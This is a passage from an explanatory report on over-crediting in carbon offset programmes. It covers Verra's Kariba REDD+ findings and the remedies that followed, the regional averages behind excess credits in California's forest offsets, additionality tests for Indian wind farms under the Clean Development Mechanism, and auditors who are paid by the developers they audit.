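Verra did not identify which credits were excess. It seems to have counted all the remaining active credits as excess and the other 10.3 million excess credits as already retired. If so, companies had retired about 21.9 million Kariba credits, and nobody can tell whether a given buyer's credits include any of the excess.

The excess may well be larger than 15.2 million. Verra compared the forecast with later deforestation in the same reference area, which the project's developers had chosen, rather than with matched forests, as independent researchers do. Correcting only the amount of deforestation would also leave any error in the estimate of carbon per hectare. The ratings firm Sylvera's *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025) puts that error at about a third, based on the firm's 2021 work.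 Climate Home News mentions rating agencies' estimates that Kariba may have produced up to 30 times too many credits.

South Pole's leaked estimate of 27 million is far higher than Verra's figure, and reddmonitor, in *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, complains that Verra never explained the difference. The difference may be partly because South Pole's figure, which is slightly more than Verra ever issued, presumably includes credits that never reached the market. illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, a defence of the project, puts the real reductions up to June 2021 at 13.6 million tonnes after correction. Subtracting that from the 42 million verified leaves an excess of about 28 million, close to South Pole's estimate.

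### The correction that should have recovered the excess

To deal with this problem, VM0009 required each project to periodically compare the forest loss forecast for its reference area with the actual loss there. If the forecast had been too high, the project kept the credits already received but got fewer in later periods, until its real savings caught up with the credits issued.

According to illuminem, this correction at Kariba would have begun with the period after June 2021. About 2 million of the 13.6 million tonnes belonged in the buffer pool, so the project could properly have sold 11.6 million credits over ten years, or 1.16 million a year. At that rate, working off an excess of 15.2 million would have taken 13 years, until about mid-2034. CGI would have had to protect the forest throughout without receiving any new credits.

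Accounting Today reported in 2023 that, according to South Pole, keeping the project running cost at least $60,000 a month, which would come to more than $9 million over thirteen years. The correction therefore depended on the developer choosing to continue with almost no income from credits. CGI withdrew, so Verra had no later periods from which to deduct the excess credits.

South Pole's main defence rests on this mechanism. In its *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba REDD+* (2026), the firm says that it applied VM0009 correctly and that the withdrawal "negated" a correction that would otherwise have recovered the excess. The firm describes the rules fairly, and it also concedes that there was an excess. But even a perfect correction would not have given buyers what they thought they had bought. A company that used an excess credit for its emissions in 2021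 would have been relying on forest that CGI had yet to save, and in some cases would not save for more than a decade.

### What became of each remedy

Verra's general rules on excess credits are written for developers that are still in its programme. *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025), a commentary from CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that analyses climate solutions, describes these rules. A developer must cancel any excess credits it still owns and make up the rest from future issuances or by buying replacements. If it doesn't act within 60 days of a notice from Verra, Verra can impose sanctions on its account. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to a project that has withdrawn, and CGI had no other active project that Verra could hold back.

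Verra could therefore only ask CGI to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them. It sent the request by letter on 23 September 2025. Two days later, according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*, CGI replied that Verra had given no detail to support its findings and demanded the documents within seven days. CGI also pointed out that Verra had issued the credits itself after five audits, and asked why it had noticed nothing at the time. The company asked for a moratorium on compensation until it had examined the evidence. Verra told Climate Home News that it had received "a positive response" from CGI, but gave no details.

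CGI was entitled to see the calculations behind a demand of that size. Its point about the audits is a weaker defence of the numbers, because the auditors had only checked the project's claims against a forecast that VM0009 allowed. The audits do show that CGI was not alone in accepting the forecast.

Some holders of active credits accepted the invitation. South Pole asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million it still held, about half of all the active credits, and TotalEnergies told Trellis that it had made the same request for its own. South Pole's cancellation left CGI to replace 12.7 million credits, minus any that other holders cancelled.

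Verra cancelled the 5.0 million credits in the buffer pool because, with the project gone, it could no longer count on anyone to protect or monitor the forest, and it assumed that some of the stored carbon might already have escaped. The cancellation covers possible losses behind the 11.6 million good credits and replaces none of the excess. If illuminem's corrected figures are right, only about 2 million of the 5 million buffer credits represented real reductions. Verra says it will keep monitoring deforestation at Kariba remotely and will cancel more credits from the common pool if losses exceed the project's contribution.

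The 10.3 million retired excess credits keep their status, and their owners do not have to do anything. This avoids harm to the climate only if someone cancels an equal number of sound credits elsewhere. By early December 2026 there was no public report that CGI had done so, and Verra did not mention compensation when it closed its second review in June 2026.

Even replacing all 10.3 million credits might not make up the difference, because CGI would be free to buy cheap credits from other forest projects. If only about a tenth of those credits represented real emission reductions, in line with the independent studies, the replacements would amount to about 1 million tonnes.

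Verra has had more success with developers who stayed. When it found about 5 million excess credits at 22 cookstove projects run by C-Quest Capital, the developer had to compensate for them, according to ESG Post's *Verra cancels 5 million overissued carbon credits linked to C-Quest Capital*. C-Quest had a good reason to settle, because its projects were on hold in Verra's registry during the review. But when Verra rejected a group of failed rice-farming projects in China and asked the developers for compensation, they had still not compensated for nearly 2 million credits more than a year later, according to Climate Home News.

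### The incentive to over-claim and leave

Badgley and his co-authors argue that Kariba exposes a flaw in the rules themselves. A developer who learns that a project has received many excess credits can either stay, paying for staff and audits while receiving no new credits for years, or leave and keep the money from past sales. A developer who foresees this choice has a reason to seek a high baseline at the start.

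The correction is most likely to fail where the excess is largest. A developer who has received one year's worth of credits too many can work them off quickly and go on selling, so it has little reason to leave. At Kariba, staying would have meant about 13 years without new credits, and buying 15.2 million replacements would have cost about $55 million at $3.60 each, the price Badgley and colleagues quote for the lowest-rated REDD+ credits.

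None of this proves that CGI planned to over-claim and leave. CGI ran the project for more than a decade, including years when credits sold for less than a dollar, and it gave other reasons for withdrawing. The argument depends only on the incentive, which exists whatever CGI's motives were.

Verra could not easily have paid in CGI's place. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing the 10.3 million retired credits alone would cost around $37 million, while Verra began 2025 with less than $24 million in net assets. Replacing credits from other projects could cost even more. Companies have already used 290 million credits from Verra's four older forest methodologies. If a tenth of those needed replacing, it would cost about $104 million at $3.60 each.

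### Who is liable

The buffer pool was the other possible source of replacements. It held 72 million credits, so covering the retired excess would have taken about 14% of them. In October 2023 Verra said that the pool "can handle even this unique and extraordinary situation". Two years later a spokesperson told Trellis that it "was never designed to compensate for over-issuance". The statements don't quite contradict each other, because the first also listed compensation from the developer as the remedy for excess credits. But the first statement must have reassured buyers about the pool, which Verra later declined to use for them.

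A reasonable argument against using the buffer pool to make up for a bad baseline is that it would spend other projects' contributions and leave real forests with less cover against fire. Badgley told Trellis that some other buffer pools, such as those behind California's offset market, can serve broader purposes. In his view, a pool exists to protect buyers from problems outside their control.

As a result, each party can assign responsibility to another. Verra sees its job as setting and enforcing standards, and holds developers and buyers responsible for commercial matters. CGI says that Verra issued the credits, and South Pole says that it followed Verra's method. Volkswagen says that Verra has confirmed its retired credits are still valid. Jonathan Crook of the nonprofit Carbon Market Watch told Climate Home News that it was unclear what would happen if CGI refused to pay, or whether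 anyone would be held liable.

Buyers may still be sued. A credit's status in Verra's registry does not settle whether an advertisement based on it was misleading, and Trellis notes that Apple and BP have lost German cases over the quality of the credits behind their carbon-neutral claims. A customer who sued over Kariba could cite Verra's finding of excess credits, but it would be hard to show that a particular company had bought them because no list identifies the bad credits.

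### The auditors re-examine their own work

Verra's second review covered trophy hunting inside the project area, the tracing of funds and the sharing of revenue with local communities. In September 2025 Verra sent questions on these issues to the firms that had audited the project and gave them 90 days to respond. It published the outcome in June 2026. The auditors had rechecked their site visit reports, community interviews and financial records, and found no evidence that the project had broken Verra's rules in any of the three areas.

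South Pole welcomed the result, but it is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The auditors were judging their own earlier work, and finding a serious breach would have raised the question of why they had missed it. They also looked only at evidence they had gathered years before Wentzel acknowledged to the New Yorker that trophy hunting took place across the project area and that he had no paper trail for the money. Verra emphasised this limit and explained that CGI's withdrawal had prevented the auditors from collecting new evidence.

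## California's forest offsets: how regional averages produced excess credits

Developers in California's forest programme have much less influence over their baselines than South Pole had at Kariba. A state agency, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), sets the standard, and its formula compares each forest with a regional average that no developer can alter. The programme has still issued tens of millions of excess credits, which forest owners could get without breaking any rules.

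Under the state's cap-and-trade programme, large polluters must hand CARB an allowance for every tonne they emit. They may use offset credits in place of up to 8% of the total until 2020, 4% from 2021 to 2025 and 6% from 2026. Forest projects can be anywhere in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska. CARB had issued 193 million credits by September 2020, worth about $2.6 billion, according to *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). More than 80% came from forest projects.

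### Credits for being above average

Most of the forest credits reward improved forest management, which means running a forest so that it stores more carbon, for example by letting trees grow longer between harvests. When a project begins, surveyors measure the carbon in its trees. The developer then models how the owner would have managed the forest over the next 100 years without credits, and the average carbon in that scenario is the baseline. The project receives the difference straight away:

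**upfront credits = (carbon per acre at the start − average carbon per acre in the baseline) × acres − deductions**

Any owner could claim that without credits he would have cut down the forest, so CARB doesn't let the baseline fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre in forests of the same broad type in the same region. CARB takes this average from the US Forest Service's survey plots. The baseline scenario must also be legal and financially feasible, but it doesn't have to match what the owner intended to do.

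Projects with lower baselines receive more credits, and 89% of the projects that Badgley and colleagues analysed had baselines within 5% of the floor. One developer explained in its paperwork how it used an optimisation method to get as close to the floor as possible. The number of upfront credits, which made up about 63% of the programme's credits, therefore depends almost entirely on the common-practice figure.

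There is a reasonable case for paying owners at the start, because the money pays for surveys and gives people with unusually carbon-rich forests a reason to keep them. In return, they must keep the carbon stored for 100 years. The credits represent a real benefit if the owner would otherwise have logged the forest down to the regional average, but that average has to come from comparable forests.

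### Who gains from a regional average

Suppose that half of a region is wet forest near the coast and half is dry forest inland. Under ordinary management the wet forest holds 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre and the dry forest 90, so common practice for the region is 120. Four owners with 10,000 acres each consider applying. Leaving out deductions, their upfront credits would be:

| Forest | Carbon at the start (tonnes an acre) | Credits using the regional average | Credits using the average for that forest type |
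|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, ordinary management | 150 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Wet, logged harder than usual | 130 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Dry, ordinary management | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, managed to store more carbon | 110 | 0 | 200,000 |

The first owner earns about $4.1 million for a forest just like its neighbours, at the price of $13.67 a credit used by Badgley and colleagues. The second owner also gets credits, despite having logged more than usual, while the only owner who has done anything for the climate gets none.

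The regional average in this example is accurate, but using it would produce excess credits even if every owner enrolled, because owners of wet forest would gain credits while owners of dry forest would not have to give any up. In practice, enrolment is voluntary and the averages are public, so the owners who apply are mostly those whose land already holds more carbon than the average. This is another case of adverse selection, because developers can't change the average but can look for land that exceeds it.

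The Southern Cascades, a region of northern California and southern Oregon with more of these projects than any other, resembles the invented example. CARB's region combines three areas that the Forest Service keeps separate. Mixed conifer forests hold an average of 150.5 tonnes an acre in the wet western area and 120.6 and 100.6 tonnes in the two drier ones. CARB's common practice figure for all three is 121.8 tonnes, so an ordinary forest in the west qualifies for almost 29 credits an acre. Nearly all of the region's projects are in the west.

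### Rebuilding the averages

Badgley and colleagues estimated how many credits projects would have received under a better comparison. By September 2020 CARB had credited 74 improved-management projects under its compliance rules, 72 of which started above common practice. The public paperwork was detailed enough to analyse 65 of them, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of all credits in the programme.

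The team copied the mix of tree species from each project's paperwork and trained a classifier to match it to the Forest Service's standard forest types. They then averaged only the region's survey plots of those types and recalculated the credits with the new average as the floor, assuming that developers would again choose the lowest baseline allowed. To check their data, they ran CARB's original calculation and reproduced the number of credits issued almost exactly.

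"Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program" found net over-crediting of 30.0 million tonnes, or 29.4% of the credits analysed (90% interval 20.1% to 37.8%), after subtracting the shortfall at projects that received too few credits. The interval covers only sampling error in the Forest Service's data, not mistakes in classifying the forests. At $13.67 each, the excess credits were worth about $410 million.

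One over-credited project in northern California consists mostly of tanoak and Douglas fir. In that region, tanoak forests average 192 tonnes an acre and Douglas fir forests 123, but CARB's average also includes ponderosa pine, at 60 tonnes, which lowers the average. About half of the project's credits were excess.

A project in New Mexico is a more extreme case. Its forest is largely Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland. CARB's 2011 and 2014 rulebooks set common practice for that woodland at zero, so any forest in the region would have qualified for credits. The project received 4.4 million credits, worth about $60 million. Badgley and colleagues judge all of them excess, because the forest held less carbon than comparable forests nearby.

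The new averages have weaknesses too. Three projects on the northern California coast appear to have received too few credits, because the classifier labelled them as tanoak forest, which holds less carbon there than the redwood and fir in CARB's average. But tanoak often takes over after loggers remove the more valuable conifers, and the conifers may return, so some of this under-crediting may not be real. Data are also scarce in Alaska, where one large area has only 79 survey plots, which CARB used to issue more than 9.5 million credits.

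The result implies an over-crediting ratio of about 1.4, far below the 10.7 that Swinfield and colleagues found for rainforest projects, but the two figures measure different things. Badgley and colleagues, unlike the rainforest researchers, accepted the claim that owners would have logged down to the typical level and corrected only the estimate of that level. If an owner never intended to log, every upfront credit is excess, so the true share of excess credits could be well above 29.4%. It could also be lower if some owners would have logged below the typical level, though the team finds it implausible that nearly all of them would have.

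Badgley and colleagues' estimate doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They explain in their 2021 summary that some developers probably exploited the averages on purpose, but a landowner could benefit without knowing that anything was wrong.

### How the regulator and developers defend the programme

The Climate Action Reserve, a nonprofit registry, devised the method for the voluntary market, and CARB adopted it along with the original averages. CARB stated in its 2011 and 2014 rulebooks that combining areas with very different amounts of carbon changes common practice by no more than 10%. The Southern Cascades figures contradict this, since 121.8 tonnes is 19% below the western area's own average.

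CARB also requires developers to submit a project for listing within a year of its start. *Appendix 5*, CARB's responses to public comments on the 2026 rule changes, calls this deadline "an important screen for ensuring additionality". The deadline can exclude projects that were under way long before anyone thought of credits, but it does little to exclude forests that nobody was going to cut, because their owners can file on time.

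In March 2026, landowners with offset projects argued in the California Forest Carbon Coalition's *Proposed 2026 Amendments to the Cap-and-Invest Regulation* that projects with stable forests and a history of successful audits carry less risk and should get faster reviews. Successful audits are good evidence that the trees exist and that the developer applied the formula correctly. But auditors do not judge whether the regional average suits the forest, and a stable forest may be one that the owner never planned to log.

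The programme has also had academic support. In a study quoted in REDD-Monitor's *California's forest offsets do not address climate change* (2017), Stanford researchers considered the additionality requirements stringent. They looked at each project's ownership, inventory and logging data. Later researchers had more projects to study and could compare them directly with similar land.

### Later tests

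Nina Randazzo of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, led a second test of the averages, *Improved assessment of baseline and additionality for forest carbon crediting* (2023). Her team focused on mixed conifer forest in the Southern Cascades and used the same Forest Service survey as CARB, but accounted more fully for how the species mix varies with geography and climate. According to EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market*, many of the credits were not warranted. EDF's *The importance of additionality and accurate baselines for carbon credit integrity* (2023) reports that several projects did not hold significantly more carbon than the team would expect under typical private management.

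EDF wants to improve the programme rather than abolish it, so its agreement with Badgley and colleagues gives their finding some added support. But the two studies share a data source, and Randazzo's covers only the region where the problem was already most obvious.

Neither study measured whether owners had changed how they managed their forests. In *Are carbon offsets actually working?*, an interview with the Public Policy Institute of California, a researcher who had studied this reported "very little evidence that most projects actually changed forest management". Satellite records for 90 credited projects support this. From 1985 to 2020, management such as logging disturbed about 0.16% of the project land a year, compared with 0.22% in the surrounding regions, so the enrolled forests were already under less pressure. After the projects began, logging did not fall detectably relative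 to matched land over either three or five years. Only timber investment firms appeared to cut less.

Five years is a short time in a 100-year commitment, and some early cutting can help a forest store more carbon later. There was also so little logging to begin with that a modest reduction would be hard to detect. But CARB issued most of the credits at the start, and the benefit they represent has yet to appear.

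The most recent test, *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects* (Song, Aldy and colleagues, 2025), studied 62 projects in 20 northern states, 34 in California's programme and 28 in the voluntary market. It used the exact locations of Forest Service plots to match the projects to similar land outside them. Before enrolling, forests in California's programme had been gaining carbon relative to the matched land, while those in the voluntary market had been losing it. This would be expected if owners choose the market that pays them most, since California rewards carbon already in the trees and the voluntary market pays more gradually for growth.

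Song and colleagues then simulated how much owners would earn under each set of rules. The simulated choices matched the real ones only if the baselines assumed about twice as much logging as had taken place. They conclude that, with realistic baselines, the projects in California's programme were not additional, and those in the voluntary market had issued about 1.8 times as many credits as they should have. These results imply more over-crediting than the 29.4% estimate, but they depend more on a model of forest growth and owners' decisions.

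### A buffer pool under strain

CARB's buffer pool is supposed to cover losses of stored carbon for 100 years. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley, Chay and colleagues, 2022) estimates that fires in the programme's first decade caused losses of 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of all the credits that projects had contributed to cover a century of fires. Credits set aside for other risks can also cover fires, so the pool was not empty, but those risks are serious too. Losses from a single disease, sudden oak death, could equal 82% to 159% of the credits set aside for diseases and insects. The disease kills tanoak, one of the carbon-rich species that earned some projects their excess credits, so the crediting formula also attracted forests that are more likely to need the buffer pool. The pool could not have covered the over-crediting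 either, because it held 24.6 million credits in October 2020 and the estimated excess was 30.0 million.

### What California has changed

In May 2025 two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, urged lawmakers to end the use of offsets (Mulkern, *California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say*, 2025). Lawmakers kept offsets, but that September they changed how offsets affect the cap. The state must now permanently retire one allowance for each offset credit that a company uses (Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, *California reauthorizes cap and invest program providing market certainty for clean investments*, 2025). CARB adopted the corresponding rules in May 2026 and expected them to take effect on 1 September.

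Suppose the cap is 100 million tonnes and companies use 6 million credits, of which 29.4% are excess. Under the old rules, they could emit 106 million tonnes while the forests saved about 4.2 million, for a net total of 101.8 million. Under the new rules, CARB removes 6 million allowances, so emissions stay at 100 million and the net total falls to 95.8 million. Excess credits no longer push emissions above the cap, but forest owners are still paid for savings that didn't happen. The change also doesn't help when a company outside the programme buys the credits for a voluntary climate claim.

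CARB has not changed the formula. Its answers to comments state that the 2026 amendments do not change its calculation procedures, and staff put off changes to the forest rulebook until a later revision. The 2025 legislation requires CARB to report on offsets by 31 December 2026 and to update all its offset rulebooks by 1 January 2029. Pacific Forest Trust's *Improving CARB Offset Protocols* (2026) criticizes the rulebooks for going a decade without a scientific update. Washington State, which had copied California's forest rules, acted sooner, and its Department of Ecology's *Chapter 173-446 WAC* (2026) announced amendments in June 2026 to fit the rules better to local forests.

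Song and colleagues predict that stricter baselines would end the over-crediting but also drive away so many forest owners that total emission reductions would fall. Badgley and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of forest might have to be excluded because they have too few survey plots for a reliable average.

Better averages would come too late for most of the credits already issued. By the end of 2021, companies in California and Québec, whose carbon markets are linked, had handed in almost 159 million of the 231 million credits issued by then. CARB can invalidate a credit for some years after issuing it, for instance because of a material misstatement, but correctly applying the official average is not a misstatement. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that CARB had cancelled any credits because of its averages. In 2015 it corrected its average for New Mexico's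 woodland from zero to 8.74 tonnes an acre, but the project there still received its 4.4 million credits under the earlier rules.

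## Indian wind farms: crediting projects that would have been built anyway

The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was stricter on paper than California's rules for forest owners, who can earn credits without showing what they would have done otherwise. Every CDM developer had to show that the project needed the money from credits. Governments created the CDM under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 so that industrialised countries could meet part of their emission targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. It became the world's largest offset programme. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) projects that it will have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, 23% of them from wind power.

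### How the CDM tested additionality

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) requires a developer to pass either an investment analysis or a barrier analysis, and then a check on common practice. A project that is the first of its kind in the country qualifies automatically.

For the investment analysis, the developer calculates what the project would earn without credits, usually as a yearly percentage return. The developer then compares this return with a benchmark, the lowest return investors would accept. A project whose return falls below the benchmark counts as needing credits. *How additional is the CDM?* (Cames and colleagues, 2016), a report for the European Commission, notes that more than 90% of renewable energy projects relied on this test.

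For the barrier analysis, the developer describes some other obstacle, such as a lack of trained workers or private capital. The obstacle must block the project but not every alternative, and CDM registration must help overcome it.

The common practice check guards against implausible claims by requiring developers to explain how their project is essentially different from any similar ones already in the country. But projects in the CDM don't count as similar, so if every new wind farm in a country registers, wind power can never become common practice there. Developers can also narrow the comparison to one region if they justify it. Cames and colleagues examined a sample of 30 projects, including 14 Chinese and Indian wind farms. The developers of all 14 wind farms had narrowed the comparison to a region, and the developers of only three of the 30 projects had identified anything similar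 outside the CDM.

### How a profitable wind farm can qualify

The developer supplies the figures for the investment analysis, including the construction cost, the expected output and often the benchmark. An auditor checks them, but knows much less about the project than the developer.

Suppose a wind farm costs $10 million to build, runs for 20 years and sells its electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour. Maintenance costs $120,000 a year, and investors want a 12% return. The developer expects to sell 25,000 megawatt-hours a year but writes 23,000 in the application. Each megawatt-hour would earn 0.9 credits, and each credit would sell for $10.

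| | Developer's real forecast | Forecast in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold a year (megawatt-hours) | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| Yearly income after maintenance, without credits | $1.38 million | $1.26 million |
| Return without credits | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Return with credits | 15.1% | 13.5% |
| Result at a 12% benchmark | Profitable without credits | "Needs" credits |

Lowering the forecast by 8% is enough to qualify. The developer could also keep the real forecast and claim that investors want 13%.

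A sensitivity analysis should catch such cases, because the developer has to vary the main assumptions and show that the conclusion holds. In this example, 10% more output than the application forecasts would raise the return to 12.7%, above the benchmark. But Cames and colleagues found that nearly all developers in a random sample dismissed even variations of 10% as implausible.

Some developers appear to have worked backwards from the benchmark. Most Indian projects set it at their own company's required return, and credits typically raised the projected return by two or three percentage points, just enough to clear it. In China, where nearly all wind projects used an official benchmark of 8%, about 70 projects cleared it only by assuming unusually high credit prices, up to €17. There could be a partly innocent reason why returns clustered just above the benchmark, since a developer whose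 project would lose money even with credits has no reason to apply. But some developers reported preparing one investment analysis for the CDM and another for their lenders.

### Comparing wind farms with their neighbours

To show that a project didn't need credits, a researcher would normally have to know its true costs and the lowest return its owner would accept. Calel and colleagues avoided this by comparing wind farms in the same state and year. If somebody built a wind farm without credits, it must have looked worth building. A better wind farm must have looked worth building too, so any credits it received were unnecessary.

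They counted a credited farm as clearly better than an uncredited one if it was at least as large, its site was at least as windy, and it was at least as close to a grid connection. Larger farms spread fixed planning costs over more turbines, windier sites produce more electricity to sell, and shorter connections cost less and lose less power. Farms built in the same state and year received the same official price for their electricity.

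Two wind farms ten miles apart in Gujarat were both completed in 2011. Jangi, with a capacity of 91.8 megawatts, received credits, while Surajbari, with 7.5 megawatts, did not. Surajbari was also three miles farther from the nearest substation, and the researchers estimated that its site would yield about 5% less power per megawatt. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi should have been too.

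The researchers applied this comparison to 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. They recorded each farm's location to the nearest village, estimated its output from hourly weather data and calculated its distance from the grid. Of the registered farms, 257 (54%) were clearly better than at least one uncredited farm. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits, or about 27 million. If polluters used all of those credits instead of cutting their own emissions, the credits increased global carbon dioxide emissions by about 27 million tonnes.

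Indian wind power should be a favourable case for the CDM, because earlier assessments had found that high building costs were holding it back and that credits could make a large difference. The 52% is also meant as a minimum, since a farm may have needed no credits even if there is no inferior neighbour to prove it.

#### Worse than a lottery

Calel and colleagues then simulated a lottery that randomly assigned the same number of registrations each year among the farms that were built. In 996 of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave clearly better farms fewer credits than the CDM had.

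The approval process helps to explain this. India's national authority had to approve projects before they went to the UN. It wanted them to contribute to the country's development, and large farms in windy places contribute most. The authority did not check additionality itself. According to a 2008 American diplomatic cable, a senior official said publicly that it took the developer "at his word". The CDM's Executive Board then had about five applications to decide every working day, and it approved more than 95% of those that reached it.

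The rejected and abandoned applications support the same conclusion. The researchers traced 124 of them to wind farms that developers built anyway, so those farms didn't need credits. Yet only 43% of those farms would have counted as clearly better, compared with 54% of the registered farms.

#### How far to trust the comparison

The method assumes that nothing else made the credited farms less profitable than their neighbours. In one check, the team used about 200 approved projects for which it could find no wind farm, perhaps because the developers never built them. If the method often mistook weak projects for strong ones, many of these should have looked clearly better than an uncredited farm, but only 6.8% did.

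The researchers also repeated the calculation under stricter assumptions:

| Assumption | Credits to clearly better farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 27.0 |
| Only developers with an earlier CDM wind farm | 17.5 |
| At least two inferior uncredited farms | 14.4 |
| Without credits, the farm would have been only as large as the next-largest inferior one | 8.3 |
| Comparison within the same village and year | 4.2 |
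| Comparison between farms of almost equal size | 2.5 |

The last two figures are low partly because few farms have such a close match, but the drop in the last row also shows that the main result depends heavily on size. A 90-megawatt farm is probably a better investment than a 7-megawatt one nearby, but it is less certain that the developer could have raised the money for all 90 megawatts without credits. Even in the fourth row, which allows for this, about 16% of the credits went to capacity that would have been built anyway.

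Calel and colleagues acknowledge that credits may have had indirect benefits, such as helping to establish the industry. But to make up for the unnecessary credits, each of the other credits would have had to save 2.12 tonnes instead of one. For indirect benefits to make up the difference, the credited farms would have had to cause half of all the wind power that India built outside the CDM, which seems unlikely.

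"Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?" applies the Indian result to the whole Clean Development Mechanism and estimates 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions worldwide. This estimate is much less certain than the Indian result, because the programme also credited very different activities, such as destroying industrial gases.

### Results across project types

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, from the CDM and from other programmes. The project types they could assess had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. They estimate that 812 million did not represent real reductions. They put the real share at less than 16%, although their totals work out at slightly more. It varies widely by type:

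| Project type | Share of credits judged real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines too high |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | Factories produced extra gas to destroy |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Overstated use of the stoves and savings of wood |
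| Wind power in China | 0% | Farms viable without credits |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | Forests already logged less than average |

Additionality is only part of the problem. Projects that destroy HFC-23 pass any additionality test, because without credits or a legal requirement, no factory has a reason to pay for destroying the gas. But the credits were so valuable that some factories made more of it. Two CDM plants produced less of this waste gas during periods when they could not earn credits for it.

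The pooled figure has several weaknesses. Its zero for wind power rests on one study of 1,494 Chinese projects, which found no statistically significant evidence that credited farms were less viable than others. Probst and colleagues count this as no reduction, though some of the farms may have needed the money from credits. They leave out the Indian study because it identifies only the most obvious projects that would have been built anyway.

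The forest estimate combines studies by West's and Guizar-Coutiño's teams, whose results differ for many individual projects. For the 26 projects that both teams evaluated, the estimated share of credits representing real emission reductions was 10.5% using West's results and 18.5% using Guizar-Coutiño's.

The 14 studies also don't cover a representative sample of the market. For example, they include no landfill gas projects, which Cames and colleagues consider likely to be additional. The 16% therefore describes the credits that researchers have been able to test, not the chance that any particular credit is good. Other omissions inflate the 16% instead. Probst and colleagues made no deduction for carbon that later escapes, or for evidence that forest developers overstate the carbon in each hectare by 23% to 30%.

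### The case for a lenient test

The main argument for leniency is that nobody can observe a developer's intentions. Companies build power plants for political and strategic reasons as well as for profit, and a modest payment can determine whether they go ahead with a project they are unsure about. Since August 2008, CDM developers who want credits have had to give notice within 180 days of starting a project. Like California's listing deadline, this rule excludes only those who act too late. A test strict enough to exclude every project that didn't need credits would also reject many that depend on the money.

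IETA (2017), the emissions-trading industry's association, defended the CDM on broader grounds in a letter to two of the researchers who wrote *How additional is the CDM?* It argued that the programme had steadily improved and that its benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings.

How much a wrongly rejected project matters depends on what the credits are for. Suppose that 100 developers apply, 40 of whom need the money, and that each project would earn 100,000 credits:

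| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and needed credits | 36 | 20 |
| Approved, but needed none | 48 | 12 |
| Real reductions (million tonnes) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Extra emissions that the credits permit (million tonnes) | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Net increase in emissions (million tonnes) | 4.8 | 1.2 |

CDM credits went to polluters with legal limits on their emissions, so each wrong approval raised emissions, while a wrong rejection could only raise the polluters' costs. The lenient test would be better for the climate if the credits were simply a subsidy, or if the buyers would have emitted as much without them, because it leads to 3.6 million tonnes of reductions instead of 2.0 million.

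Cames and colleagues argue that the CDM's reforms addressed the wrong problem, mostly reducing wrongful rejections and doing little about wrongful approvals. They would stop testing intentions where credits make little difference to profits. Instead, they would exclude most wind and hydropower outside the least developed countries and keep project types such as landfill gas, where credit revenue matters more to the decision to build. The private market has moved in this direction. Probst and colleagues report that Verra and Gold Standard, another standard-setter, no longer accept new wind projects in most countries, and in 2024 the Integrity Council withheld its quality label from credits issued under the existing renewable energy rules. But Verra's *Additionality assessment*, a draft tool for its own projects, is still based on the CDM's tests.

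### The Paris Agreement's replacement

The CDM no longer accepts new projects. Its successor, the crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, has stricter requirements. Under rules that governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021, developers must still show that an activity would not have happened without the mechanism, but the assessment must now consider all relevant national policies. The CDM's legal check covered only binding requirements.

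Turning those principles into a working test has been difficult. A study published by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2024) found that the CDM's methods could not carry over without changes and that members of the new mechanism's Supervisory Body interpreted the requirements very differently.

Under the Paris Agreement, a country can also lose by approving a bad credit. Most developing countries had no emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, so they lost nothing when they approved credits for a wind farm that would have been built anyway. Every country now has a climate pledge, and a country that transfers a reduction abroad must add it back to its own reported emissions. If the reduction wasn't real, the country has to make up the difference at home to keep its pledge. This gives governments a reason to be careful about what they approve, but only if their pledges are already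 hard to meet.

Some old credits will remain in circulation. Calel and colleagues cite an estimate that the Glasgow agreement could bring CDM credits for 3 billion tonnes into the new system.

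## Auditors paid by those they audit: carbon offsets and a trial in Gujarat

Accredited auditors approved the Indian wind farms, the rainforest projects and the Californian forests before any of them earned credits. The failures were partly due to the rules, which auditors apply but don't write. But the rules also left many questions to the auditors' judgment, and in most carbon programmes the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

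In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial in *Science*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that it is a mistake to rely on auditors paid by those they audit to ensure the quality of carbon credits. Cynthia Giles ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. They think auditors favour their clients partly because strictness loses them business and partly because of unconscious bias.

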